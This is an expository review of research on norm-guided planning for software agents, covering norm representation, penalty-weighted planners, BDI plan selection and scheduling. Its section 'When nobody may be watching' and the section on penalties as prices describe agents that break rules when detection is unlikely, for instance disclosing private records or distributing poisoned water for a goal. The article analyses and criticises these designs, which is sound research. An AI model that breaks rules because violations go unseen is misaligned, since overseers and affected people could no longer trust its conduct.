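# Planning with human norms: how AI agents take norms into account, and why most of the research has concerned artificial agents

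## What it means to know a norm and to plan with it

A norm is a standard that requires, forbids or allows some behaviour, usually in a particular context. For example, passengers must have a ticket, drivers keep to one side of the road, and doctors do not discuss a patient with strangers. An agent is any program or robot that selects its own actions, and its planning is norm-guided when norms affect which plan it builds, chooses or carries out. Researchers have worked on norm-guided planning since the early 1990s, mostly with groups of software agents and rules that a designer wrote in advance. An assistant that works among people has a harder job, because people mention their norms in passing, leave many unsaid and revise them when their lives change.

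Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2025), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of a woman named Karli. She tells an AI system, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she says the system may tell her husband what prescriptions she is taking. Later, when she has children, she says it must share her health conditions with them. Prescriptions and health conditions are both part of a medical record, so her first statement, taken literally, forbids what the later ones allow and require. A human listener would treat the later statements as exceptions without noticing any problem. Olson and colleagues give a program explicit rules for doing the same.

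Such rules can help only if the agent can store a norm, recognise when it applies, and change its plan accordingly. It can have one of these abilities without the others.

Storing norms is the easiest part. In the longer version of the work, *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) turn each of Karli's sentences into a record with a few slots. For the sentence about her husband, the context slot holds the condition that a person is Karli's husband, the behaviour slot holds the act of revealing her prescriptions to that person, and the evaluation slot holds the word "optional". The agent is storing normative testimony, meaning what a person says about how others should or may behave. To act well, it needs Karli's normative belief, meaning what she actually considers permissible, which it can only infer. For example, Karli may be happy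 for her mother to know about her prescriptions but never have said so.

To recognise that a norm applies, an agent needs knowledge that the norm does not contain. Suppose a man asks the agent whether Karli takes a certain medicine. She named neither the medicine nor the man. The agent has to know that he is her husband, that naming the medicine reveals a prescription, and that revealing a prescription shares part of a medical record. Olson and colleagues use proof to decide whether a norm applies. A norm is active when the facts of the situation entail its context, and it covers an act when the description of the act entails the behaviour named in the norm. They acknowledge that their method assumes the agent has the necessary background knowledge. If one fact about Karli's family is missing, a norm will have no effect even though the agent has stored it.

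An agent that correctly concludes "she would not want this" may still do it unless something connects that conclusion to its choice of action. SocialBot, a dialogue agent that Olson and colleagues built to answer questions about its users' likes and dislikes, makes this connection by running a check before it answers. It must be able to prove that the person concerned considers the disclosure permissible, and if it cannot, it replies that it can't say. Because the norm can stop a plan but not start one, Karli's "you must" only allows the agent to tell her children if somebody asks. The designers themselves call norms in their system guard rails rather than motivators. Kammler, Mellema and Dignum (2022) design agents for simulating how populations respond to policies such as pandemic restrictions, and in their architecture norms motivate behaviour as well as constrain it.

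### The parts of a norm

Somebody has to break a norm into parts before a program can use it. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues adopt a scheme from the social sciences that records whom the norm binds, the action or condition it concerns, the circumstances in which it applies, and the sanction, or penalty, for violating it. The scheme also records whether the norm is an obligation (the agent must do it), a prohibition (it must not) or a permission (it may). In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) add a deadline. Their example is an agent that draws up plans for human rescuers after an earthquake, under a rule against building a shelter too soon after a shock.

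| Part | Train ticket, from Winikoff and colleagues | Shelter, from Shams and colleagues | Karli's husband, from Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it binds | Passengers | The planning agent | The agent she is talking to |
| Verdict | Obligation | Prohibition | Permission |
| Condition | Riding public transport | Detection of a shock | The listener is her husband |
| Target behaviour | Having a valid ticket | Building a shelter | Revealing her prescriptions |
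| Deadline | None | 3 time units after the detection | None |
| Sanction | A fine | A cost of 5 units | None |

Karli's column differs from the other two because her norm is a permission, and designers of software agents have often had little use for permissions. Winikoff and colleagues leave them out on the ground that they do not constrain behaviour, and Shams and colleagues need none, because in their model an agent may do anything that no norm prohibits. Karli's permission matters because it makes an exception to an earlier prohibition. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, had already pointed out that a designer can write obligations and prohibitions as constraints on behaviour, but that permissions do not seem to be constraints.

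Karli's norm also has no sanction attached. If the agent tells the wrong person, she may be hurt or angry, or stop using it, but she has not specified a penalty, and most people who ask for discretion never do. Where a sanction exists, it is usually a norm itself. For example, a passenger without a ticket must pay a fine, and a further norm may cover passengers who refuse. Winikoff and colleagues remark that this chain ends at a punishment that someone can impose by force.

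Norms also differ in where they come from. Social norms grow out of repeated behaviour. People follow them because others do, and the norms fade when people stop following them or when the situations they were useful in become rare. Other norms are laid down by someone, such as a legislature passing a statute or a transport company setting ticket rules. According to Winikoff and colleagues, research on multi-agent systems (systems of several interacting programs) usually deals with norms that are laid down, so the agent only has to work out what a norm implies for its own conduct, without having to notice that norms are emerging or dying out. Karli's instructions are also laid down, although the 2025 paper has "social norms" in its title. But she is one person speaking about her own affairs, and she sets the rules in ordinary conversation and can change them whenever she likes.

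### Plans, actions and uncertain outcomes

Planning, in its textbook form, is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state of the world to one in which a goal holds. A state is a list of the facts true at a given moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. In the earthquake example of Shams and colleagues, the agent can build a shelter only if the area is secure and evacuated and no shock is under way. Building takes four time units, after which the shelter is in place and the area no longer has to stay empty. One of the agent's goals is a survivors' camp, which requires a secured area and a shelter. Any sequence of actions that brings about both is a plan for the camp.

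This picture assumes that the agent knows what each action will do. When it does not, researchers commonly use a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s, a)$ for taking that action in that state. The probabilities are known and depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A fixed sequence of actions is no longer enough, because the agent cannot be sure which state its first action will lead to. It needs a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward.

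Uncertainty changes what it means to comply with a norm. Suppose that Karli's agent can send a prescription list to an address that reaches only her husband nine times out of ten, but one time in ten reaches a colleague who shares his inbox. Sending the list carries a one-in-ten chance of a violation, so it is neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbidden, and someone has to decide whether that chance is acceptable.

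### Regimentation and enforcement

A designer who wants an agent to respect a norm can use regimentation or enforcement. Regimentation treats the norm as a hard constraint that the agent cannot violate. Enforcement leaves the agent able to violate the norm but attaches consequences to doing so. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) lists a single central authority, a group of agents with police powers, and the agent itself as possible enforcers.

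Regimentation is attractive because it guarantees compliance, but *Governing Governance* (2017) raises two objections to it. First, the designer may be unable to impose a hard constraint, since that takes either direct control over the agent's program or a physical barrier. Second, an agent sometimes ought to break the norm, for instance by speeding in an emergency. Winikoff and colleagues make a similar point with the example of people who left home during a complete COVID lockdown because they felt they had to see their families. On this view, norms are useful partly because agents can violate them, and a system that rules out violation will behave rigidly in situations nobody foresaw.

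An agent that can violate a norm needs a way to compare the norm with its goals before deciding whether to comply. Shams and colleagues give the survivors' camp a value of 18 units and building the shelter too early a penalty of 5. Suppose the shock has passed but the three time units have not, and waiting would mean losing the camp. Breaking the norm then scores 13 and keeping it scores 0, so the agent starts building. If the penalty were 20, it would wait. The calculation treats the penalty like any other disadvantage, so the agent's good behaviour depends on somebody having set the figures sensibly.

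Winikoff and colleagues doubt that people weigh norms like this. Besides comparing the price of a ticket with the likely fine, a passenger may care about being a good citizen or dread the embarrassment of getting caught. So their agents compare options by properties such as speed, cost and loss of reputation, and a designer need not combine these into a single number. Given the ticket rule, an agent may add the step of buying a ticket, ride without one knowing the risk, or decide to drive instead after taking the ticket or the fine into account.

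By these definitions SocialBot uses regimentation, since it never makes a disclosure that fails the check. That is a defensible choice for a privacy assistant. Karli did not assign a value to keeping her medical records private, and she would hardly be reassured to learn that the agent had done so and might disclose them whenever a goal was worth more. The emergency objection still has some force, however. If Karli were unconscious and a paramedic asked what she was taking, an agent that could only consult her past sentences would have to refuse unless one of them covered the case.

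### How norms entered research on multi-agent systems

Early work treated norms as something like traffic rules. Shoham and Tennenholtz gave a preliminary account in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and developed it in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), where they credited Moses and Tennenholtz with first stating the idea explicitly. Shoham and Tennenholtz imagined a building full of mobile robots, each with a different programmer. One person could not control them all, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would get little done. But if every robot keeps to the right, there are no head-on collisions, and neither central control nor negotiation is needed. Such a law rules out some plans, such as those that involve driving on the left, but lets each planner count on what the others will do. Some laws restrict the robots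 more than others. On a grid of $n$ by $n$ squares, a crude law sends every robot along the same winding route through all the squares. This prevents collisions, but a robot may need on the order of $n^2$ steps to reach a nearby square. A subtler law, for a fairly small number of robots that can perceive their immediate neighbours, lets a robot complete a trip in roughly $3n$ time units that would take $n$ on an empty grid. The guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys the law, so the question of whether to violate it does not arise.

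Other researchers made norms part of the agent's reasoning. Drawing on cognitive and social science, Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi argued in the 1990s that an agent should be able to recognise a norm as a norm and decide whether to adopt it. Dignum's *Autonomous agents with norms* (1999) distinguished norms at a private level, a contract level and a level of general convention. It expressed them in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and outlined a design for agents that use them. The design built on the BDI agent, which its programmer describes in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. By 2006 the field was known as normative multi-agent systems, and Boella and colleagues defined such a system as one in which agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms and the system specifies how far agents may modify them. They also suggested that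 norms might be essential for artificial agents that collaborate with humans.

### The claim about neglect

Two decades later, Olson and colleagues judged that little of this had been applied to humans. In their 2025 paper, they acknowledge that others have formalised how agents learn norms and reason about them, but argue that planning with norms "has been less explored, only within communities of artificial agents", and that the existing work ignores how norms change. They repeat this criticism in almost the same words in the 2026 version. The criticism combines judgments about the amount of research, its setting and its method, and some of these could be right even if others are wrong.

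How much of this research concerns human-AI settings depends on what counts as one. The earthquake agent of Shams and colleagues plans for human rescuers, who set its goals and choose among the courses of action it offers, and its design allows for new norms when it has to plan again. But its norms are given in a formal notation with penalties already specified, which is very different from Karli changing her mind in conversation. Winikoff and colleagues still list norms that change while the agent is running as future work.

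## Searching for a plan under norms

A planner that builds plans from individual actions can use norms in its search in three ways. It can discard every plan that violates a norm, which is regimentation applied to whole plans. It can score each plan by the total value of the goals it reaches, minus a penalty for each violation. Or it can fix the goal, assign a penalty to every action and violation, and look for the plan with the lowest total. The second method lets an agent give up a goal to keep a norm, which the third rules out because every plan it compares must reach the goal.

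All of this takes a lot of computing, and many norm-aware agents avoid it by choosing from a plan library, a stock of plans written in advance. Krzisch and Meneguzzi point out in *Planning in a Normative System* that such an agent can do little beyond what is in its library.

### Weighing goals against penalties

Shams and colleagues add norms, several goals and actions that take time to the textbook planning problem. An action's preconditions must hold from start to finish, and its effects appear only at the end. Two actions may overlap unless their conditions or effects contradict each other, but the agent cannot start both at the same instant. Each goal has a value and consists of facts that must hold together at some moment in the plan.

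A norm is a tuple

$$n = \langle d,\ a_{con},\ a_{sub},\ dl,\ c \rangle$$

in which $d$ is the operator, either $o$ for an obligation or $f$ for a prohibition. The action $a_{con}$ triggers the norm, $a_{sub}$ is the action that the norm requires or forbids, $dl$ is the deadline, counted from the end of the triggering action, and $c$ is the cost of a violation. The earthquake example has two norms:

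$$n_1 = \langle f,\ \textit{detectShock},\ \textit{buildShelter},\ 3,\ 5 \rangle$$

$$n_2 = \langle o,\ \textit{detectPoison},\ \textit{stopWater},\ 2,\ 10 \rangle$$

The first is the rule against building a shelter too soon after a shock. The second requires the agent to stop distributing water within two time units of finding poison in it. Each time the agent performs the triggering action, this creates a new instance of the norm with its own deadline. If the agent starts to detect a shock at time 3 and detection takes one unit, the ban on starting a shelter lasts until time 7. The agent violates a prohibition by starting the forbidden action before the deadline, and an obligation by reaching the deadline without having started the required action. A stricter variant counts an action only if the agent both starts and finishes it in that period. This suits a rule such as one requiring the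 main road to be blocked within five units of an earthquake.

A sequence of actions $\pi$ counts as a plan only if it reaches at least one goal. Its utility is

$$\textit{Utility}(\pi) = \sum_{g \in G_\pi} v(g) \;-\; \sum_{n \in N_{vol(\pi)}} c(n)$$

where $G_\pi$ is the set of goals the plan reaches, $v(g)$ is the value of a goal, and $N_{vol(\pi)}$ is the set of norm instances the plan violates. Breaking the same norm twice therefore costs twice as much. To find the best plan, Shams and colleagues use answer set programming, in which the programmer writes down what a solution must look like and a general-purpose solver finds everything that fits. They prove that the solver's answers correspond exactly to the plans the definitions allow. The programmer still has to find a suitable maximum plan length by experiment, and they describe the program as a proof of concept.

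The agent in the earthquake example can run a hospital, worth 25, as well as the survivors' camp, worth 18. The hospital needs medics, water and medicine. Medics and water are there from the start, so the agent only has to get the medicine, which takes three time units. The camp takes much longer, because the agent must detect a shock (one unit), evacuate the area (five), secure it (three) and build the shelter (four).

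Adding the two values gives 43, but the formal description of the example, in the first appendix, does not allow any plan to score that much. There the agent can build a shelter only if no shock has been detected, yet it can evacuate the area only if one has been, and none of its actions ever removes the record of the shock. The camp is therefore impossible and the best available total is 25. The program in the second appendix omits the no-shock condition from the shelter action, which makes the camp possible. Shams and colleagues report three plans from that program:

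- The first runs only the hospital and scores 25.
- The second reaches both goals but breaks the shelter rule twice, so it scores 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33.
- The third reaches both goals without a violation and scores 43, which makes it the best.

The durations explain the two violations. The four steps to the camp add up to 13 units, the maximum plan length in the program, so the agent has to detect a shock at time 0 and start building the shelter at time 9. The ban from that first shock ends at time 4. The agent can break the rule twice only by detecting two more shocks, at times 7 and 8, just before it builds.

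So the example never puts the agent in the position for which Shams and colleagues designed the model, where keeping a norm means losing an important goal. It also exposes a weakness in how they represent events. Detecting a shock or poison is an action that the agent chooses to perform, although real shocks and poison occur whether or not anyone has planned to detect them. An agent that never tests the water is never obliged to stop it, and the utility formula does not penalise the agent for not testing. In the wider design, the agent would plan again after new observations, but the program does not include this step.

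### Norms on single actions and norms on whole plans

Krzisch and Meneguzzi start from classical planning, in which each action takes one step, and write their problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard input format for planners. One of the two kinds of norm they use is the conditional norm, a tuple $\langle \mu, \chi, \rho, C \rangle$, where $\mu$ is obligation or prohibition, $\chi$ is the context, $\rho$ is an action and $C$ is the penalty. In their example, an agent in England must drive on the left or incur a penalty of 20.

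A planner can check such a norm by looking at a single state and the action taken there, but the check is crude for obligations. Under this definition, an agent violates an obligation in any state where the context holds and it does not perform the required action. The agent in England would therefore break the rule to drive on the left whenever it did anything else, including parking the car. A prohibition on driving on the right would be closer to what the rule means.

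Their second kind of norm concerns the whole plan, and they write it in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. They use seven operators from a later version of PDDL and do not allow one operator inside another. In the table, $\varphi$ and $\psi$ stand for simple facts.

| Operator | What the plan must satisfy | When a violation becomes final |
|---|---|---|
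| at end $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true in the last state | Only when the plan ends |
| always $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true in every state | As soon as $\varphi$ is false |
| sometime $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true in at least one state | Only when the plan ends |
| at-most-once $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true in at most one state | When $\varphi$ is true a second time |
| sometime-after $\varphi\ \psi$ | If $\varphi$ is true, $\psi$ is true then or later | Only when the plan ends |
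| sometime-before $\varphi\ \psi$ | If $\varphi$ is true, $\psi$ was true earlier | When $\varphi$ is true and $\psi$ has never been |
| always-within $t\ \varphi\ \psi$ | If $\varphi$ is true, $\psi$ is true at most $t$ steps later | When $t$ steps have passed without $\psi$ |

The last column follows from the definitions and matters because a planner has to judge plans before it has finished them. Krzisch and Meneguzzi say that a partial plan is in *absolute violation* if no continuation could make it compliant, and in *current violation* if it breaks a norm now but might still satisfy it. If a courier must visit the depot at some point, a plan that has not yet included the visit is in current violation, and a planner that discarded such plans would lose almost every good route. If a driver must never enter the pedestrian zone, a plan that has already entered it is in absolute violation,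 because no later step can undo the entry.

These operators leave out a lot. Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, decided against using the same version of PDDL because it has no "until" operator. She wanted norms that come into force, bind the agent until some condition releases it, and may later come into force again. Neufeld, who works on agents that learn by trial and error, also finds linear temporal logic limited for reasoning about norms, but usable for the constraints that follow from certain sets of norms.

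### Changing the search

Krzisch and Meneguzzi add norms to uniform-cost search, a standard method for finding the lowest-cost route to a goal. The planner keeps a list of partial plans, called the frontier. It repeatedly removes the plan with the lowest cost, checks whether it reaches the goal and, if not, extends it with each action possible at that point. As long as no action has a negative cost, the first plan it removes that reaches the goal has the lowest cost. Krzisch and Meneguzzi change this procedure according to the agent's objective.

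An agent searching for a compliant plan discards any extension of a partial plan that is in absolute violation. It keeps partial plans that are in current violation, since later actions may correct them, but does not accept one as a solution until the violation ends.

The planner can also search for a plan that violates a norm. It then keeps every extension and accepts only a plan that violates the norm. Krzisch and Meneguzzi suggest that an agent entering an unfamiliar system might break a norm to find out what the sanction is.

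An agent that minimizes total cost also keeps every extension, but the timing of penalties matters. It adds the penalty for an absolute violation immediately. For a current violation it waits, because the plan may still satisfy the norm, and adding the penalty too early could make the best plan look worse than it is. Suppose that a plan of six actions reaches the goal at a cost of 6, while a norm with a penalty of 4 is still unsatisfied. The planner raises the plan's cost to 10 and puts it back in the frontier instead of accepting it. If a compliant plan of eight actions then comes out of the frontier, the planner accepts that plan. If the planner finds no plan with a cost below 10, the six-action plan comes out again and the planner accepts it despite the violation.

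According to Krzisch and Meneguzzi, this guarantees the plan with the lowest cost. But the guarantee depends on how the planner handles duplicates. Uniform-cost search normally discards a partial plan if a lower-cost one has reached the same state. This can be a mistake when norms apply to whole plans, because two partial plans may leave a courier at the same corner with the same parcels when only one of them included a visit to the depot. The planner has to treat these plans as different, and the published pseudocode does not specify this.

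Krzisch and Meneguzzi also adapted Graphplan, a planner that builds a graph of alternating layers of facts and actions, notes which of them exclude each other, and searches backwards from the goal. In the naive version, the planner finds complete solutions and then checks them against the norms. In the better version, it abandons a partial solution as soon as it detects a violation. This early check works for conditional norms, which a planner can check one state at a time. For norms on whole plans, the planner would have to carry the status of every norm backwards through the graph, which Krzisch and Meneguzzi judged too demanding to implement.

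### Where the planners failed

They tested the two versions of Graphplan and two versions of the forward search. One forward version reconstructs the partial plan every time it checks the norms, while the other stores the status of the norms, using more memory to run faster. The test problems grew steadily in size and number of norms. Some came from blocks-world, a standard exercise in restacking blocks. The others came from a drink-driving domain of their own, in which agents travel between places, enter bars, get drunk and sleep until they are sober, under a norm against driving drunk.

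On blocks-world problems with conditional norms, three of the four planners stopped producing solutions at around the fiftieth problem because they ran out of time or memory. The fourth, the version of Graphplan that prunes as it searches, kept solving them, and its running time rose only on the largest problems. In the drink-driving domain, the forward planners were faster than both versions of Graphplan. Krzisch and Meneguzzi suggest that this difference may arise either because blocks-world allows more actions in parallel, which suits Graphplan, or because the drink-driving problems were easier.

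When the norms applied to whole plans, naive Graphplan solved only the small blocks-world problems, and the pruning version could not be tested because it does not check such norms. The forward planners performed about equally, although the one that stores norm status was somewhat faster on large problems. It also seemed to use more memory, but those measurements varied too much to be conclusive. The experiments measured only running time and memory use, not how often the lowest-cost plan breaks a norm, which a person living with the agent would presumably care about more than its running time.

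### Why checking every case scales badly

Krzisch and Meneguzzi made a theoretical comparison between their planners and an earlier design that relied on an existing planner. That design, presented in *Norm-Aware Planning* (Panagiotidi and Vazquez-Salceda, 2011), wrote norms into the PDDL description so that a standard planner could take account of them without being rewritten. An agent may violate a norm, but it must then satisfy a further norm that repairs the breach, for example by paying a fine. The planner looks for the most profitable plan that leaves no obligation pending and no violation unrepaired.

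Panagiotidi develops the approach in her thesis with an example about a pizza courier on a motorbike in the Eixample district of Barcelona. The courier has two deliveries to make and must not drive the wrong way down a street, deliver late or exceed the speed limit. She first wrote these norms in temporal logic and gave them to a planner called TLPLAN, which drops partial plans that break a formula. She had to make the planner treat the end of the plan as the end of time. Otherwise a formula such as "the courier eventually pays the fine" would never fail, since he might always pay later. The altered planner gave sensible answers but was slow. Even with two deliveries and three norms, it searched more than 100,000 states in most runs and 1,000,000 in some. Some runs took up to five minutes, and others never finished.

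She introduced her second method, the PDDL encoding, largely to save time. It adds facts for each norm that record whether the norm is in force, whether the agent is violating it, and whether either was true in the previous state. Every action must also update the facts about the previous state for every norm. The updates use a "forall" command that runs through all the people, vehicles and streets to which the norm might apply.

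That command requires the most computation. To check whether a given person on a given vehicle has gone the wrong way, the planner looks at combinations of three streets. Ten streets give $10^3$ = 1,000 combinations for each pair of person and vehicle, and twenty streets give 8,000. In general, a norm with $k$ variables ranging over $m$ objects produces $m^k$ cases. The planner checks all of them in every state it considers, including cases that never arise in the plan. Krzisch and Meneguzzi conclude that the approach is feasible only for small problems, and Panagiotidi herself acknowledges that the calculation depends heavily on the number of possible instances.

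Another of their criticisms, that Panagiotidi's planners can return only compliant plans, is wrong, at least about the thesis. Her courier breaks no norms when he has enough time. When both deliveries are urgent and he cares equally about time, penalty points and fines, he speeds and drives the wrong way. When fines matter three times as much to him, he obeys the traffic laws and delivers a pizza late. Her planners do exclude plans in which he violates a norm and never makes up for it.

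### When nobody may be watching

The planners described so far treat the result of each action as certain, and none includes a chance that a violation goes unnoticed. Panagiotidi mentions that an agent with an even chance of being caught could count a fine at half its cost. She adds that whether it should do so depends on its morals.

Moser Fagundes and several colleagues made that calculation part of the planning problem. In an early version, Fagundes attached to each norm a "reaction", which follows when an agent violates it, and used a Markov decision process to find the best policy given those reactions. Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues presented the normative Markov decision process as a way for an agent to estimate what an electronic contract is worth, and how likely it is to break the terms, before signing. The definition in Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014), *Norm Monitoring with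 Asymmetric Information*, is the tuple

$$\langle S, A, T, R, N, D \rangle$$

The first four parts make up an ordinary Markov decision process, with $T$ for the transition probabilities and rewards that depend on the state alone. $N$ is the set of norms, each with a penalty $\rho_n$. The function $D$ gives the probability $D(n)$ that the authority enforcing the norms will detect a violation of norm $n$. An agent that knows $D$ and cares only about its own reward can treat each state as worth

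$$R(s) \;-\; \sum_{n\ \text{violated in}\ s} D(n)\,\rho_n(s)$$

and then look for the best policy in the usual way. This also covers violations that happen by accident. If an action has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a forbidden state, the expected penalty in that state counts for a tenth of its size when the agent evaluates the action.

Meneguzzi and colleagues illustrate the effect of detection with a grid of 25 cells, in which an agent travels from one corner to the opposite one. Stopping in the middle cell is illegal. An agent that stops there loses 1 point if the authority catches it and gains 0.5 if not. If the probability of detection is $d$, the average gain from an illegal stop is $0.5(1-d) - d = 0.5 - 1.5d$, which is positive when $d$ is below one third.

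However, the agent may be wrong about $d$. Meneguzzi and colleagues trained eleven agents at detection rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then placed them all in a world where the rate was 0.5. The agents that had learned at lower rates incurred more sanctions than they expected, so they could tell that their policy was wrong. Agents that had learned at higher rates received no such signal, because an agent that never parks illegally doesn't find out how rarely anyone checks. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest that an authority could use this by enforcing a norm strictly when an agent arrives, then saving money by relaxing enforcement once the agent has formed its habits.

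### Penalties as prices

That advice makes sense only for agents that weigh violating a norm against what they would gain, and critics can object to the whole approach on this ground. A prohibition is supposed to rule out an action, but once the planner has converted it into a numerical penalty, an agent with enough to gain will violate it.

In the earthquake example, suppose the agent finds poison in the water before anyone has gone for the medicine. Getting the medicine takes three time units, but the agent must begin stopping the water within two, so it loses the hospital if it obeys. If it leaves the water on, it gains 25 from the hospital and loses 10 as a penalty. An agent that follows the utility formula would therefore keep distributing water it knows is poisoned to run a hospital. A penalty above 25 would stop it, but not if someone added another sufficiently valuable goal that also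 needed water.

In Panagiotidi's last two experiments, the courier faces the same streets, deadlines and fines, and only the weight he gives to time changes. At a weight of 8 he speeds and delivers late, and at 13 he also drives the wrong way down a street. Such an agent has even less reason to comply when detection is uncertain, because it expects no penalty for a violation that nobody can detect. If it looked after Karli's medical records, it would expect no penalty for a disclosure she never heard about.

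Hard constraints avoid all of these results, but they leave the agent with no plan if every route to the goal violates some norm or if two norms conflict. Emergencies are the obvious example. Panagiotidi's firefighter must call for reinforcements before entering a burning building, even if the nearest station is too far away for help to come in time.

How strong this reply is depends on the goal. If the drink-driving domain has no option of sleeping, a drunk agent that wants to drive home has no compliant plan. Returning no plan is then the right answer, but the planner that minimises total cost must reach the goal, so its agent drives home drunk whatever the penalty. The model of Shams and colleagues has the same defect in a milder form. Their agent can give up the camp if it can pursue the hospital instead, but because a plan must reach at least one goal, an agent with only the camp to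 build would choose a plan scoring −82 (a goal worth 18 and a penalty of 100) over doing nothing. A designer can correct this by letting the agent do nothing, with a utility of zero. The search still can't determine which norms the agent may break when no compliant plan exists, so the designer has to decide that.

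## Agents that choose among ready-made plans

BDI agents usually choose a plan from a library instead of searching for one, and a norm can affect which plan they choose. If no plan in the library complies with the norm, the agent cannot build one that does.

### How the agent selects a plan

A plan in such a library has a trigger, a context condition and a body. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues give an example in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, in which software assistants support a human team during a flood. The trigger is a report that flooding in an area has reached a medium level. The context condition is that this area is high-risk and two other areas are not, so that one can take the evacuees and the other can send emergency services. The steps in the body are to isolate the flooded area, evacuate everyone in it, and deploy the emergency services.

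The agent uses its library in a repeating cycle. It updates its beliefs from what it perceives, and each new belief or goal counts as an event. For each event, it looks up the plans whose trigger matches and discards those whose context condition is false. It adopts one of the remaining plans as an intention. It then carries out a step of one of its intentions and starts the cycle again. If a step is itself a goal, the agent goes back to the library for a plan to achieve it.

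Norms can affect this cycle at several points. An obligation can arrive as an event that gives the agent a new goal. A prohibition can remove plans from the candidates, and a sanction can change which candidate the agent prefers. A deadline can change the order in which the agent carries out its intentions.

In *Norm-based Behaviour Modification in BDI Agents*, Meneguzzi and Luck (2009) used the first two of these. Their agent adds a goal for each obligation and suppresses plans that would violate a prohibition. They implemented the method in an extended version of AgentSpeak(L), a BDI programming language. As Winikoff and colleagues point out, such an agent cannot decide to violate a norm, so the method amounts to regimentation.

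### Norms in a schedule

*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) describes agents that may violate norms because they lack time. Its programming language, N-2APL, is meant for agents that may not be able to meet all their goals and obligations before the deadlines. For example, an agent that has agreed to review papers for a conference will be blacklisted if it is late. The obligation becomes a goal with a deadline. The priority of an obligation or prohibition depends on how important it is to avoid the sanction for violating it. The programmer ranks all the goals and sanctions and states how long each plan takes.

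The agent then builds a schedule, starting with the highest-priority plan. It adds a plan if that plan and everything already on the schedule can still meet their deadlines. It rejects a plan that would violate a prohibition ranked above the plan's goal. Plans that need the agent's undivided attention run one after another, and the rest can run in parallel.

Suppose the reviewing agent has a family emergency that will take three hours. It also has two reviews to write, one for a major conference and one for a workshop. Each takes two hours and is due in six hours. The agent schedules the emergency first and the conference review second, finishing after five hours. The workshop review would not be finished until hour seven, so the agent drops it and accepts the sanction. If the emergency took five hours, the agent would drop both reviews.

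It would also drop twenty reviews, because a goal outweighs any number of lower-ranked goals and sanctions. Similarly, the scheduler compares a plan only with the highest-ranked prohibition it violates, so a plan that violates ten minor prohibitions is no less acceptable than one that violates a single minor prohibition. The utility formula of Shams and colleagues, by contrast, adds up the penalties.

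Alechina and colleagues chose a ranking for speed. They prove that finding the best possible schedule is computationally intractable, whereas the time their method takes grows only with the square of the number of plans. Their method gives a weaker guarantee, however. If one plan clashes with two others of equal priority that are compatible with each other, the agent may choose the single plan and lose the other two. They also prove that scheduling becomes intractable again if prohibitions have deadlines, so N-2APL leaves those out and cannot express a temporary ban such as the earthquake agent's shelter rule.

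These proofs are the only evaluation in the 2012 paper. Dybalova (2017), in *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives*, implemented N-2APL as part of a larger framework and tested a prototype with mixed teams of people and software agents in a computer game.

### Obligations the programmer did not foresee

A standard BDI agent ignores an obligation if its library has no plan triggered by that obligation. *N-Jason* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) extends the BDI language Jason to handle this case. An N-Jason agent extracts the required act from the obligation and checks whether it already has a plan for that act. If so, it adopts the plan with the obligation's deadline and priority, and schedules it alongside its other intentions much as N-2APL does.

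They illustrate this with a robot that serves beer in a pub. While it is busy with orders, a fire alarm goes off and the robot receives an obligation to be at the exit, coordinates (0, 0), by time 115. Its program contains nothing about fire alarms, but it has a plan for moving to given coordinates. The obligation has a higher priority and an earlier deadline than the next order, so the robot heads for the exit first. The order stays on the schedule, and the robot will go back to serve the beer unless something else intervenes.

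The robot can follow the obligation because the obligation and the robot's program use the same name for the act. The robot could not interpret an instruction to "leave the building". Lee and colleagues built a prototype and call the pub example "extremely simple", but the example contains a scheduling mistake. At time 100 the robot has three orders that take ten time units each, one due at 115 and two due at 130. It drops the order due at 115 as infeasible, although it could complete all three on time by serving that customer first.

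### Checking a plan before adopting it

Suppressing whole plans, as Meneguzzi and Luck had done, can rule out acceptable ways of carrying them out. If one area is unsafe, the agent should not evacuate people to it, but may still be able to use the evacuation plan with a different destination. Meneguzzi and Luck later worked with three other researchers on ν-BDI, an agent design that applies norms to particular ways of filling in a plan.

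The flood example has five areas, numbered 1 to 5, and only area 1 is high-risk. One norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area. Another requires emergency services to come from one of the next three areas, here 2, 3 or 4. The plan itself requires evacuees to go to a lower-numbered area than the one that sends the emergency services. This leaves six combinations of destination and source.

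Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, which rules out the three combinations that send people to area 2. Two others bring the emergency services from area 5, which is too far away. The only combination that complies with both norms evacuates people to area 3 and brings the services from area 4.

An agent that looked only at its current beliefs would miss the first problem, because area 2 is not yet unsafe when the agent chooses its plan. A ν-BDI agent has the information to notice the problem, because its programmer specifies the effects of every action. The agent can use these effects to calculate what it will believe after each step, assuming that every action succeeds.

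A compliant plan can still be a bad one. The only emergency worker in the example, Lee, is in area 3, so a plan that deploys the services from area 4 sends nobody. Meneguzzi and colleagues let the agent violate norms, one at a time if necessary, when it could not otherwise achieve its goal, and they use utility to decide when a violation is worthwhile. They tested their algorithms in a running agent and report that the algorithms need very little computation compared with the rest of the agent's reasoning. This result doesn't show whether people would agree with the violations the agent chose.

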